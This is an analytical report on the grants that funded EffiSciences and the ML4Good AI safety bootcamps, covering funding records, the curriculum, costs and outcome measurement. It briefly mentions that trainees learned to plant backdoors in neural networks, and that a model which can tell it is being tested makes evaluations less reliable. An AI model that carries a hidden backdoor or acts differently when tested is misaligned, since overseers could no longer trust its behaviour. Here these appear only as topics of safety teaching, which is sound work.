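# Open Philanthropy grants to EffiSciences and the ML4Good AI safety bootcamps

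## What EffiSciences was and who paid for it

EffiSciences is a French non-profit that recruits students and researchers to work on large-scale risks, above all those from artificial intelligence. It began as a student group in January 2022. It is best known for ML4Good ("Machine Learning for Good"), a ten-day residential bootcamp in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Groups in several other countries have since copied the bootcamp, and in 2024 EffiSciences' AI safety unit gave rise to a separate organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, supplied more than half of the money on record for EffiSciences' own work in 2022 and 2023. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money arrived after the first bootcamps.

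Several of the people who built the organisation came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Andréoletti, a co-founder and doctoral student in computational biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, helped start an effective altruism group there. Florent Berthet, the director, had earlier co-founded the movement's French association. In a review of the first year's work on the online forum LessWrong, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet wrote that the team had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees by June 2023, and named three topics: AI safety, biological risks and climate change.

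Besides the bootcamp, the programme included the Turing Seminar, an accredited course of ten two-hour sessions. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who led the AI safety unit, taught it at ENS, at ENS Paris-Saclay and on the MVA, a master's degree from which many graduates go into AI research. The course covered what current AI systems could do, then how they might become dangerous, and finally interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The team also condensed the seminar into a single training day, which cost €100 in food, and ran talks and hackathons (short events at which teams work on a technical problem). By its own count it reached 700 students. Dana and colleagues reported that four self-study groups soon lost momentum, and that the team thought it had spent too much time and money, about €12,000, on its hackathons.

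One reason to do this work in France was that the country trains some of the world's best mathematicians and computer scientists. EffiSciences also maintained, on its page at Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, that France had no route into AI safety until EffiSciences began to build one. Dana and colleagues argued that most of Europe's strongest students had not yet heard about the gravest risks of AI, so a recruiter could find people whom nobody else was looking for. They also argued that AI ethics had academic standing in France but AI safety did not, so a student drawn to AI safety might have to choose between it and an academic career. Accredited courses at well-known universities were a way to let students pursue both.

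Students who finished a course still needed an internship or a doctoral place, and France had very few in AI safety. Dana and colleagues called the existing routes "clogged" and attributed the seminar's weak record of drawing people in partly to MVA students looking for relevant internships in France and finding none. EffiSciences could fairly claim to have helped students start towards a career in the field, but the final step depended on jobs it did not control. Its plans for 2023 and 2024 therefore included internships of its own and possibly a research laboratory in Paris.

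### Open Philanthropy and field-building

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is now called Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The grants it listed alongside its first one to EffiSciences include money for farm animal welfare, ageing research and cleaner air in South Asia. A separate part of its giving concerns global catastrophic risks, which are events that could do harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI.

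Within that part, one programme pays for field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them rather than funding the research itself. Open Philanthropy described the aim as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Money cannot buy research that nobody has the training to do. A course costs little compared with a researcher's salary, so a few graduates who spend years in the field could justify the cost of teaching everyone else. This works only if those graduates would not have entered the field anyway, which a grantmaker can rarely observe. The grantmaker has continued to support field-building despite this uncertainty, and Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* offers money for this type of work.

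EffiSciences was a small recipient by the programme's standards. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $388,890 to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and $11 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism in a single grant.

### The FTX grant of 2022

The first recorded grant to EffiSciences came from the FTX Future Fund, which awarded it $135,000 in April 2022 to promote research on global priorities among French students and academics, and to build a community of people willing to work on them. The fund gave AI safety, biosecurity and climate change as examples. The fund's website has since disappeared, but copies of the grant entry made by other people survive.

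The fund belonged to the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It launched in late February 2022 and by June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). An open call that ran for three weeks from 28 February drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards, a success rate of about 4 percent. An award to EffiSciences in April would fit that timetable, but the fund's staff also chose grantees directly, and the entry for EffiSciences does not identify the channel.

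FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had a grant of $158,000 that FTX had not yet paid. He looked for other money, found none by his college's deadline and left on 1 February 2023.

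Grantees who already had their money worried that they might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing, a procedure known as clawback. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who did not, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen worried grantees had contacted, told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many would wait. FTX had two years from the filing to bring a claim. Some grantees also felt uneasy about keeping money that might have come from defrauded customers, and at least one was trying to give it back.

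No public evidence shows whether FTX paid EffiSciences the full $135,000, or whether EffiSciences returned any of it. The circumstances suggest that at least part of it arrived. Seven months passed between the award and the bankruptcy, and the 90-day window opened only in mid-August, so a payment made in the spring or early summer would have fallen outside it. EffiSciences was also spending money in 2022. It held a hackathon for about 150 students in October, and it had run its first bootcamp by November, since most members of the study groups that started that month had already attended one. No grant from Open Philanthropy is on record before January 2023. If FTX paid nothing, EffiSciences must have had donors who appear in no public list, which seems less likely.

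### The grants of 2023

The collapse also changed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. FTX's fund had spent $132 million in the same field in four months, and many of its grantees now needed help at the same time. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most of its longtermist funding (money for work meant to protect the long-term future) but still considered urgent requests. It then invited applications from FTX grantees who had not received their money, or who had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would judge them by its usual test of cost-effectiveness, that it expected to set a higher bar than before and that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. It also promised to give some weight to stability and continuity.

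EffiSciences, an FTX grantee, received $9,600 from Open Philanthropy in January 2023, two months after FTX's bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy published nothing to indicate that it meant the grant as a stopgap. In a few lines, it said the money was for programmes that encourage students to pursue research on existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), and gave AI alignment, biological risks and climate change as examples. It called EffiSciences "a university student group", though the organisation had four employees by June.

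A much larger grant of $205,000 followed in July 2023. The amount and month come from third-party compilations of grant data, not an Open Philanthropy page, so the grant's exact purpose remains unconfirmed. Other evidence fits the figure well. Dana and colleagues were openly looking for money at the end of June. Later that year, EffiSciences reported on its Manifund page that its funds would last until the end of April 2024 and named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants as its most recent funders. Two grants of around $10,000 could not have paid four employees for that long.

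Lightspeed Grants was a new scheme that aimed to make decisions quickly, and most of its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators estimated how much value each project would create at different levels of funding, and the funders then reviewed their reasoning. EffiSciences received $10,000 for general support, out of $9.62 million the scheme recommended in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), through which Tallinn also gives, listed the grant in a table alongside its own recommendations and named EffiSciences itself as the receiving charity. EffiSciences received nothing in that round from the other sources in the table.

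| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $135,000 | Promoting research on global priorities in France and building a community around it | Copies of the fund's deleted list |
| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $9,600 | Programmes that encourage students to research existential risks | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $205,000 | Unconfirmed | Third-party grant data |
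| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants (Jaan Tallinn) | $10,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Open Philanthropy's two grants total $214,600, or 60 percent of the $359,600 awarded across all four grants. If FTX paid nothing, or EffiSciences returned all the FTX money, the total falls to $224,600 and Open Philanthropy's share rises to more than 95 percent. These figures cover only awards on public record, so they exclude any gifts from private donors.

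The order of events matters more than the totals in judging Open Philanthropy's decision. Open Philanthropy had supplied less than 7 percent of the $144,600 in awards recorded up to the end of June 2023. The two French bootcamps, the seminar and the hackathons that Dana and colleagues described all took place before its larger grant of $205,000, so they are evidence of what it could have known when it decided and cannot count as results of that grant. EffiSciences had already shown it could fill a bootcamp by then, so whoever funded it in 2022 took a greater risk than Open Philanthropy did with the larger grant.

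The published purposes don't tie any money to ML4Good either. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Effective Altruism Germany $40,377 specifically for an ML4Good bootcamp, but for EffiSciences it described a programme spanning three causes, as FTX had done. EffiSciences did work on biology. Diane Letourneur, who led its biological risks unit, taught a seminar on the subject at ENS, and Manifund's *biosecurity bootcamp by effisciences* set out the programme for a training camp the organisation later planned. Work on climate change is harder to trace, and by the time of the Manifund appeal EffiSciences was describing its aims in terms of AI and biology alone. There is no published split of spending between the causes, so dividing $214,600 by the number of bootcamp participants would give a cost per head that means very little.

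Open Philanthropy also gave no reasons for the $9,600 grant beyond its general interest in field-building. It published no forecast of how many students would change career and no target for EffiSciences to meet. This is not unusual for such a small grant, since a long write-up could cost a good part of the sum. Without a forecast or target, an outsider can check whether EffiSciences did the work but not whether the work met Open Philanthropy's expectations.

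### The 2023 appeal

EffiSciences used Manifund to seek enough money to keep running for up to twelve months beyond April 2024. It planned to spend the money on salaries, written material on AI safety in France, research posts and internships, help for bootcamps abroad, and efforts to improve relations between AI safety researchers and AI ethicists. It also hoped to use its position to influence French research and policy, "with extreme care when it comes to policy".

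Applicants had to say on the form how their project might fail, and EffiSciences named two risks. The first was that AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, might get a bad name in France, which would make it harder to attract talented people. EffiSciences proposed to guard against this by talking to all sides of the AI debate. The second was that it might train people who then found no internship or job, as a shortage of places had already frustrated the seminar's students. It proposed to offer research positions itself or together with ENS. That would have required a larger and more expensive organisation, at a time when EffiSciences had less than a year's money in hand and, with FTX gone, one main funder.

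The amount the appeal raised is not public. The accounts also become harder for outsiders to interpret from 2024, because CeSIA was not at first a separate legal entity, and Berthet told a prospective donor on Manifund to support CeSIA by giving to EffiSciences.

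## How an ML4Good bootcamp is run, copied and paid for

EffiSciences modelled its bootcamp on MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp), which Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California, had run as three-week courses. MLAB taught programming to people who wanted to do technical safety work. When EffiSciences (2023) advertised its summer camp, it said it had compressed MLAB's technical programme into ten days. The organisers added material from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on why advanced AI might be dangerous and what researchers could do about it. Dana and colleagues thought ML4Good was the best programme EffiSciences had tried, and Open Philanthropy later paid for copies of it in other countries.

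### The original camp

Each camp had two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. In an early call for applicants, EffiSciences asked for French speakers and left the place and date open until it knew when applicants were available. EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, a flyer for another early camp, lists the requirements as some coding experience, at least a year of higher education that included mathematics, and strong motivation. The organisers told anyone unsure about their coding to apply anyway. The camp was free, and EffiSciences could also pay for travel.

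Motivation mattered so much because the organisers expected most of their impact to come from very few people. Dana and colleagues advised other field-builders to look for exceptionally bright or exceptionally motivated students, and thought an organiser could usually recognise them in advance. If that is right, much of a camp's success depends on whom it admits.

The trainees lived together in a rented country lodge, which in summer 2023 was a house at Chaignes, 40 minutes from Paris by public transport. In the first part of the camp, they spent about seven hours a day on technical work, much of it coding in groups.

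On the first day, participants learned PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks, and used it to write a ResNet, a network that recognises images. On the second, they wrote their own optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. They also learned to attack networks in two ways. An adversarial attack alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misread it. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training.

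On the third day, participants studied the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and other language models. A transformer predicts the next word of a text by calculating which earlier words matter most to the prediction. Participants coded each component of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, themselves instead of loading a finished version. They spent the fourth day experimenting on language models.

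Participants spent the fifth morning on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and had the afternoon free. The sixth day covered interpretability. One exercise was feature visualisation, which generates the image that most strongly activates a chosen part of a vision network. Another was the "logit lens", which converts a language model's intermediate computation into a guess at the next word, showing how the guess changes from layer to layer.

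In the evenings the teachers summarised AGI Safety Fundamentals and gave talks on safety research, and visiting machine learning researchers presented their work. Participants also spent the whole seventh day on the safety literature, comparing "prosaic" research, which tries to make systems like today's safe, with more theoretical approaches. They then chose a small project and had about a day and a half to work on it.

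### Why ten days

Dana and colleagues made the camp shorter than MLAB because they thought most of its value came from launching people into AI safety, and much less from teaching them a lot of machine learning. They wanted participants to leave knowing they could be doing useful work within two years. A short camp was also much cheaper, at about €900 a participant. The first two French camps averaged 18 people, which comes to roughly €16,000 a camp. Dana and colleagues did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how much, if any, went to paying teachers and organisers.

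The case for a short camp depended partly on EffiSciences' plan to continue the training through study groups and hackathons. But the study groups soon faded. Those that met online struggled to agree on times, and members didn't ask for help, although they could. Dana and colleagues concluded that such groups needed set weekly reading and a mentor's attention at least every three weeks. Weekly in-person meetings at ENS went better, growing from a couple of people to about 15, but only people living near Paris could attend. In a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, said the camps had little follow-up beyond occasional meetups at conferences and updates by message.

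Participants' accounts support the organisers' view of what ten days can do. One participant in the 2024 German camp wrote in *Reflections on ML4Good* that nobody would become an expert in that time, "or frankly even remotely competent". They most valued the chance to think hard about their plans among motivated people, followed by the friendships. They had wanted more technical teaching, which by then took up only about half the time. People who enjoyed a camp are more likely to write about it, so such accounts are better evidence of its limits than of its benefits.

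### Copies in other countries

EffiSciences offered to help anyone who wanted to run the camp elsewhere. It could supply teachers, the programme, the coding notebooks (files of prepared exercises) and advice on logistics. It was most interested in countries that had people close to AI safety but no way to find the most promising students, and it named Italy and India as possibilities.

Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group at the Swiss university EPFL formed by people who had met through the first French camp, ran the first copy in February 2023. Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised a German camp that August, also with help from EffiSciences. Their timetable was close to the French one. ML4Good's announcement, *Apply to ML4G Germany* (2023), allotted seven days to deep learning and three to safety literature and projects. The French camp became more international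 at the same time, because Dana and colleagues had come to favour teaching in English and accepting foreign applicants, whose level impressed them.

The first British camp followed, and in July 2024 the organisers ran one in Brazil with a local partner, the Condor Initiative. CeSIA labelled it "ML4Good 9" and credited it with starting or reviving AI safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil. By late 2024 CeSIA reckoned that others had reproduced the bootcamp more than ten times. Colombia also hosted a camp, and *AI Safety Courses*, CeSIA's list of courses that have used its textbook, includes the first camps in Asia and Canada.

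Notebooks cost almost nothing to copy, but good teachers are harder to find. Oliveira said that two experienced teaching assistants could look after 20 participants, whereas two new ones would struggle. ML4Good therefore sometimes pairs a future lead teacher with an established one. The supply of lead teachers limits growth, because camps in different regions can overlap and each needs at least one.

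Organisers revised the content between camps as ML4Good spread, and borrowed exercises from ARENA, a longer and more technical course for future safety researchers. By 2025 ML4Good was still teaching participants to build GPT-2 from scratch, but it was also teaching reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. It had added talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities and on how companies and governments might control AI, and it set aside time in the last days for career planning and individual mentoring.

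### The programme in 2026

ML4Good cut the camp from ten days to eight for 2026 and divided it into two tracks. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want jobs that require it. The governance and strategy track is for those who would rather work in policy, operations, the media or field-building. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) had announced a ten-day trial of the second track, to be held in Europe in July 2025. Applicants needed no technical knowledge. Oliveira estimated that about 40 percent of the trial's curriculum came from the technical camp.

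The announcements for 2026 list ten camps between April and October, each for about 20 people. For the spring, ML4Good scheduled technical camps in Western Europe, Central Europe, South Africa and Canada, and governance camps in South Africa and Europe. For September and October, ML4Good (2026) added technical camps in the UK and France and two governance camps in France, and expected to announce another camp in East Asia. All teaching is in English. Tuition, food and lodging are free, but participants pay for their own travel unless they can show need.

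Admission is much more competitive than the first flyer suggested. Oliveira said in 2025 that ML4Good typically received 130 to 150 applications per round, interviewed about 40 people and accepted about 20, or roughly one in seven applicants. The staff had added the 15-minute interview because applicants could now use a language model to fake enthusiasm in writing. They asked mainly about motives and plans, which mattered more to them than technical skill. ML4Good (2026) warned on the form for the 2026 camps that it would reject any application written by AI. Successful applicants prepare for 10 to 20 hours before they arrive.

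The intended participants have also changed. EffiSciences looked for students, and its flyer did not list knowledge of AI safety as a requirement. ML4Good now also wants mid-career people, partly because they are easier to place in jobs and partly because its board expects powerful AI to arrive soon and wants bootcamp graduates who can contribute immediately. It also looks for applicants who have already started learning about AI safety, for example through an online course or extensive reading. These applicants are probably more likely to end up in the field, but also more likely to have done so without ML4Good. Oliveira said that one of the organisation's main difficulties was reaching people outside the existing AI safety community.

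In *Experience report*, a project manager with no background in machine learning describes the governance camp held in Lyon in May 2026. The lectures covered how companies train language models, how evaluators test them, and why a test is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Participants also studied the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. The group included lawyers, former consultants and policy researchers. Discussions were more open than the project manager had expected, and people disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive and whether the field leaned too heavily on one philosophical tradition. The project manager did not understand some of the deeper material, and thought the camp was too broad for anyone already set on technical research but enough to let a newcomer follow the field's papers.

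### What a camp costs now

The early figure of €900 per participant is out of date. Oliveira put the average camp at about €30,000, or €1,500 each for 20 people. The cheapest had cost €22,000 for 20 participants over eight days. The most expensive she mentioned cost about €40,000, because the organisers had planned for 30 people and only 26 came. Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue, so a camp in Brazil or Colombia cost much less than one in Britain.

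Some of the grants suggest a higher figure. Open Philanthropy gave €53,000 for the 2024 German camp. According to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* (2024), a participant's account, the camp had 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. The grant therefore comes to €2,120 per participant, more than twice the original cost, and is well above the €40,000 total that Oliveira gave as the upper end. It may have covered organisers' pay that she left out of her figures, or the camp may not have spent it all.

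### Open Philanthropy's grants for the camps

Open Philanthropy made seven grants to organizations other than EffiSciences for camps in the ML4Good family. These grants total $1,369,813, more than six times the $214,600 it gave EffiSciences directly.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | In dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2023 | Lausanne AI Alignment, via Effective Altruism Geneva | not given in francs | $21,092 | Ten-day camp in Switzerland |
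| June 2023 | Effective Altruism Germany | €37,098 | $40,377 | First German camp |
| August 2023 | Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp | CHF 45,165 | $51,248 | Second Swiss camp |
| Probably before May 2024 | Dandelion Labs | £82,300 | $104,803 | Two camps by ML4Good UK |
| May 2024 | Effective Altruism Germany | €53,000 | $57,000 | German camp of 2024 |
| January 2025 | ML4Good | £114,504 | $140,382 | Camps in general |
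| Later in 2025 | ML4Good | £709,496 | $954,911 | Camps over two years |

The two Swiss grants are easy to miss because Open Philanthropy did not mention ML4Good in either description. It said only that the Lausanne group would run a ten-day bootcamp on machine learning and alignment, but Dana and colleagues counted the group's February 2023 camp as an ML4Good. The other grant record is from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz pay for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp* (2023) describes a mixture of deep learning courses, paper readings and lectures. CeSIA's course list includes this summer camp as an ML4Good, and the Lausanne group had planned a second ML4Good for that September. The numbering of the Brazilian camp also supports counting both Swiss camps, since it is the ninth only if they are included. Without the Swiss grants,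 the total is $1,297,473, still about six times what EffiSciences received.

The date of the Dandelion Labs grant is an estimate based on two pieces of evidence. CeSIA lists the first British camp before one that probably took place in June 2024. Open Philanthropy also filed the grant under an old description of field-building, which it had changed by the time of the May 2024 award recorded in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024).

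The last two grants were separate, though some databases combine them into a single award of $1,095,293 in January 2025. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) gives only £114,504 for January, and Good Ventures describes the £709,496 as following that earlier support. Open Philanthropy also converted the grants at different exchange rates, about $1.23 to the pound for the first and about $1.35 for the second. The separation matters when judging the decision, because Open Philanthropy first made a modest grant to the new organisation and only later committed to two years of funding.

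Those two grants to ML4Good itself made up four-fifths of the money. Before 2025, Open Philanthropy had paid for camps one or two at a time through local groups, at an average of about $46,000 a camp, and could have stopped after any of them. The two-year grant pays for an organisation, at about £355,000 a year. If ML4Good had no other income and filled ten camps of 20 people in 2026, the cost would be about £1,770 a participant, or roughly €2,000. That is close to the figure for Germany in 2024.

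### Erasmus+ funding

CeSIA reported in late 2024 that Erasmus+, the European Commission's programme for education and youth, had also paid for some ML4Good camps, but it gave no amounts. The first of these was probably the camp of 18 to 28 June 2024. *AI Safety bootcamp* (2024), a notice from the Polytechnic University of Valencia (UPV), invited applications for that camp from students in France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden, all EU countries. CeSIA also lists the first Erasmus+ camp between the first British camp and the Brazilian camp of July 2024, which fits the June dates.

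Open Philanthropy's $1.37 million did not pay for every ML4Good participant, because Erasmus+ paid for some camps and EffiSciences ran others from its general funds. Dividing that sum by the total number of participants would understate Open Philanthropy's cost per participant.

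## Measuring what participants did afterwards

EffiSciences published its fullest account of results on 30 June 2023, eighteen months after it began. Dana and colleagues reported that the organisation's AI safety unit had reached 700 students, more than a third of them through introductory talks, and that 30 were already steering their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. The bootcamps had the strongest results. Of the 36 people who attended the two French camps, 16 were "highly involved" in the field by the time of writing. The team estimated the camps' counterfactual effect at 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE). Across all its programmes, it counted 43 highly engaged people, whose combined work amounted to 23 FTE.

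### What "highly involved" means

Dana and colleagues counted people as highly engaged if they were convinced that AI safety was a real problem and were working on it. That work could be an internship, a policy job, private study, writing blog posts, helping to teach a course or attending MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers. The team did not break the 16 down by activity, so an outsider cannot tell how many had a paid position.

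The FTE estimate partly corrects for this by weighting people by their time. It is also meant to exclude work that people would have done anyway. For example, a student who spent half the week on AI safety, and would have spent none without the camp, adds 0.5, while someone who would have worked on it full time regardless adds nothing. The 7.4 FTE average 0.46 for each of the 16 highly involved participants, perhaps because most of them worked part-time or because the organisers attributed only part of their work to the camp.

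The estimate was also a forecast. Dana and colleagues defined it as the work people would do "in the coming months", but summarised it as 3.7 new full-time people starting work in AI safety after each camp. That makes it sound as though seven people had begun careers, but the number would be the same if sixteen students each spent a little under half their time on private study for one summer.

Some of the 43 were members of the team. In a footnote, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explained that creating the AI safety unit had enabled its founders to work in the field, and that they counted whatever work those people would not otherwise have done. The bootcamps, the seminar and EffiSciences' own hackathons account for at most 26 of the 43, so founders and volunteers probably make up much of the rest. This risks double counting, because the months a founder spends teaching bootcamps are part of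 the effort that produced the 7.4 FTE. Counting them as results too makes the organisation look more productive than it was.

EffiSciences' 23 FTE probably isn't directly comparable with estimates of the field's size, because it includes people teaching themselves. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people working at organisations that contribute to the field. It estimates that the whole field had about 400 FTE in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, though one reader objected that the method misses dozens of organisations. EffiSciences' figure would be nearly 6 percent of that total, which seems high after about a year's work by a student group.

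### The bootcamp against the other programmes

EffiSciences tried several formats within a year and reported on both the weak and the strong ones, which makes its account more useful than most publicity of this kind.

| Programme | Events | People | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar | 3 | 40 | 5 looking to train further, 2 due to teach the course the next year |
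| Training days | 3 | 45 | None given |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Talks | Several | 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Study groups | 4 | 20 | Little progress, in the organisers' view |

Of the camps' participants, 44 percent became highly involved, compared with 2 percent for the hackathons. At the seminar, five participants wanted to train further and two were future teachers. Even if these were seven different people, they would make up less than 18 percent of participants, and theirs is a weaker outcome than becoming highly involved. The hackathons cost €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved. Dana and colleagues said that if they ran another, they would have students discuss the risks of AI in depth instead of spending the time on PyTorch. They also hosted four hackathons for Apart Research, an organisation that runs such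 events internationally. These cost them almost nothing and the teams won three prizes, but most participants were already interested in AI safety, and no team had yet published its work.

Much of the difference probably comes from who attended. Bootcamp participants had applied to give up ten days of their time, while seminar students were taking a course for credit and the second hackathon was partly an assignment for an AI course. The other events also brought people to the bootcamp, and the organisers regarded the training day as a good way to recruit for it. A student who first heard about AI risk at a talk and later went to a camp would count as one of the camp's successes. The figures are a fair argument for spending more on the bootcamp, but they don't show that it would do as well without the cheaper events.

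The organisers thought the talks did poorly because students got no quick response to their questions and ideas. Engaging people seemed to them to require one-to-one contact, and a residential camp provides a great deal of it.

The study groups produced the most awkward result for the bootcamps, because most of their members had already attended one. EffiSciences designed the groups so that members would hold one another accountable and need less mentoring, but some soon gave up for lack of time and motivation once they were on their own. Enthusiasm from a camp did not always last a few months without support, so some of the 16 people the team counted as highly involved in June 2023 may also have drifted away later.

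### A worked example of cost

At the organisers' figure of €900 a place, 36 places cost €32,400, or about €2,000 for each highly involved participant and €4,400 for each counterfactual FTE. The €900 may leave out some or all staff pay, so the table below repeats the calculation with two later figures: ML4Good's average of €1,500, which includes staff, and the €2,120 per person that Open Philanthropy granted for the 2024 German camp. The last column shows the cost per FTE if the true effect was half the organisers' figure of 7.4 FTE.

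| Cost per place | 36 places | Per highly involved participant | Per counterfactual FTE | Per FTE if the effect was half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €900 | €32,400 | €2,000 | €4,400 | €8,800 |
| €1,500 | €54,000 | €3,400 | €7,300 | €14,600 |
| €2,120 | €76,320 | €4,800 | €10,300 | €20,600 |

The least favourable combination gives a cost of €20,600 per FTE, nearly five times what the organisers' own numbers imply. That is still cheap if an FTE means a year of useful research, since employing a junior researcher for a year costs more.

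However, an FTE is a rate of work, and the table does not show how long the work lasted. If the "coming months" were six months and everyone then stopped, 7.4 FTE would amount to 3.7 years of work, at about €8,800 per year of work using the lowest cost. If the same people kept going for three years, that would fall to about €1,500. The length of time participants continue can therefore change the cost per year of work sixfold, more than staff pay and the halved effect combined, and EffiSciences has published nothing about how long they continued.

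### Reasons for caution

The people who ran the programmes also judged their effects, in a post that ended with an appeal for money. They did not explain how they decided what each participant would have done without EffiSciences. They may well have asked participants and given honest estimates, but both participants and teachers are likely to overrate a programme when they have just enjoyed ten days together.

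There was no comparison group either. The camp selected people for their motivation, and motivated people are the most likely to enter AI safety without it. In a later online comment, Dana agreed that most of the people EffiSciences found who wanted to work on AI safety were "the motivated ones", and added that recruiting them could still be a mistake if it saturated the field.

Participants' accounts from 2024 show how much the counterfactual can vary. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* is by a participant in the British camp that March, who had settled on technical AI safety in 2021 with the help of a career-planning guide. They took an introductory course in early 2022, but became discouraged and stopped. In 2023, probably because of the progress of ChatGPT and similar systems, they slowly began studying again in their spare time. The camp sped up this person's progress, so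 the FTE credited to it should be the time it saved them. *ML4Good AI safety bootcamp experience report* is by a software engineer who attended that September, after two years of interest in the subject and a similar course. *Reflections on ML4Good* is by a German participant who was new to AI safety and had only a "latent interest", so the camp could have made a larger difference. All three chose to write publicly about the camp, and their accounts can't be treated as representative of other participants.

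ML4Good could make a better comparison using its own admissions records. For each camp, it turns down about 20 people after interview, and they are similar to those it accepts, especially the ones who narrowly missed a place. If ML4Good asked both groups about their work two years later, the difference in their answers would estimate the camp's effect much better than any organiser's judgement. The twelve camps it planned for 2025 would give it about 240 people in each group.

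Follow-up in 2023 was short. The team held its first camp by November 2022, so the earliest participants had less than about a year to change direction, and those in the second camp had even less. When EffiSciences sought funding on Manifund later in 2023, it repeated the figures of 700 students and 30 career changes without giving newer ones.

The figures are also of little use for judging the effect of Open Philanthropy's grants. They came out just before the $205,000 grant of July 2023, so they may have helped EffiSciences win it but cannot be a result of it. Only the $9,600 grant of January 2023 falls within the period they cover, and it would have paid for about ten places at €900 each. EffiSciences never published similar results for the year that the larger grant supported.

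### Evidence since 2023

A search found no ML4Good impact report, alumni survey or outside evaluation published between 2024 and 2026. ML4Good does collect some data, since participants agree before the camp to fill in surveys afterwards. Open Philanthropy may have seen the answers before it renewed its support. But in its public entry for the January 2025 grant, it gave only a purpose, which was to help early-career professionals develop skills in machine learning and AI alignment.

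In its announcement for the autumn 2026 camps, ML4Good published a list of well-known employers where "some of our alumni" had found roles. The list includes two public bodies, the European Commission and Britain's AI Safety Institute, and four organisations within the field: MATS, Safer AI, CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute. It is better evidence than a count of highly involved people in one respect, because the roles are at established institutions, but it doesn't show how many alumni found them. CeSIA reported a dozen copies of the camp by late 2024, and with the French camps and the twelve planned for 2025, ML4Good had probably taught around 500 people by the end of that year. The list could represent six of them or sixty. CeSIA also grew out of EffiSciences, so a job there is weaker evidence of demand from the wider field.

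Other programmes have published more about what their alumni did afterwards. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these respondents, 78 percent described their current work as AI alignment or control research, either in a job or internship (49 percent) or independently (29 percent). The response rate implies that about 157 people were eligible, so if none of the non-respondents were in the field, the true share would be about 36 percent. MATS trains people for research at a later stage, so ML4Good should not expect to match these outcomes, but it could report its own in the same way.

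The organisers of an online AI safety course with 342 participants also estimated how many already worked on AI safety when they joined. Application forms and CVs suggested that 18 participants, or 5 percent, did. The organisers later searched for participants' online profiles and sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123, or 37 percent, were working on AI safety roughly full time. This before-and-after comparison avoids counting people who were already in the field, but some of the 105 newcomers would have entered it anyway.

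Open Philanthropy has studied the question by asking people already in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team that makes its field-building grants, describes surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own giving. Respondents either worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 the team asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, and published the most common answers from 329 people. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, named by 20 percent.

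Neither ML4Good nor EffiSciences is on the survey's published list of influences, but this is very weak evidence against them. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when EffiSciences had just started, and every answer on the list had at least five mentions, so less common ones may have been left out. Seven people named either MLAB, the Californian bootcamp on which EffiSciences modelled its own, or REMIX, a related one, so a short bootcamp can evidently matter a great deal to some careers.

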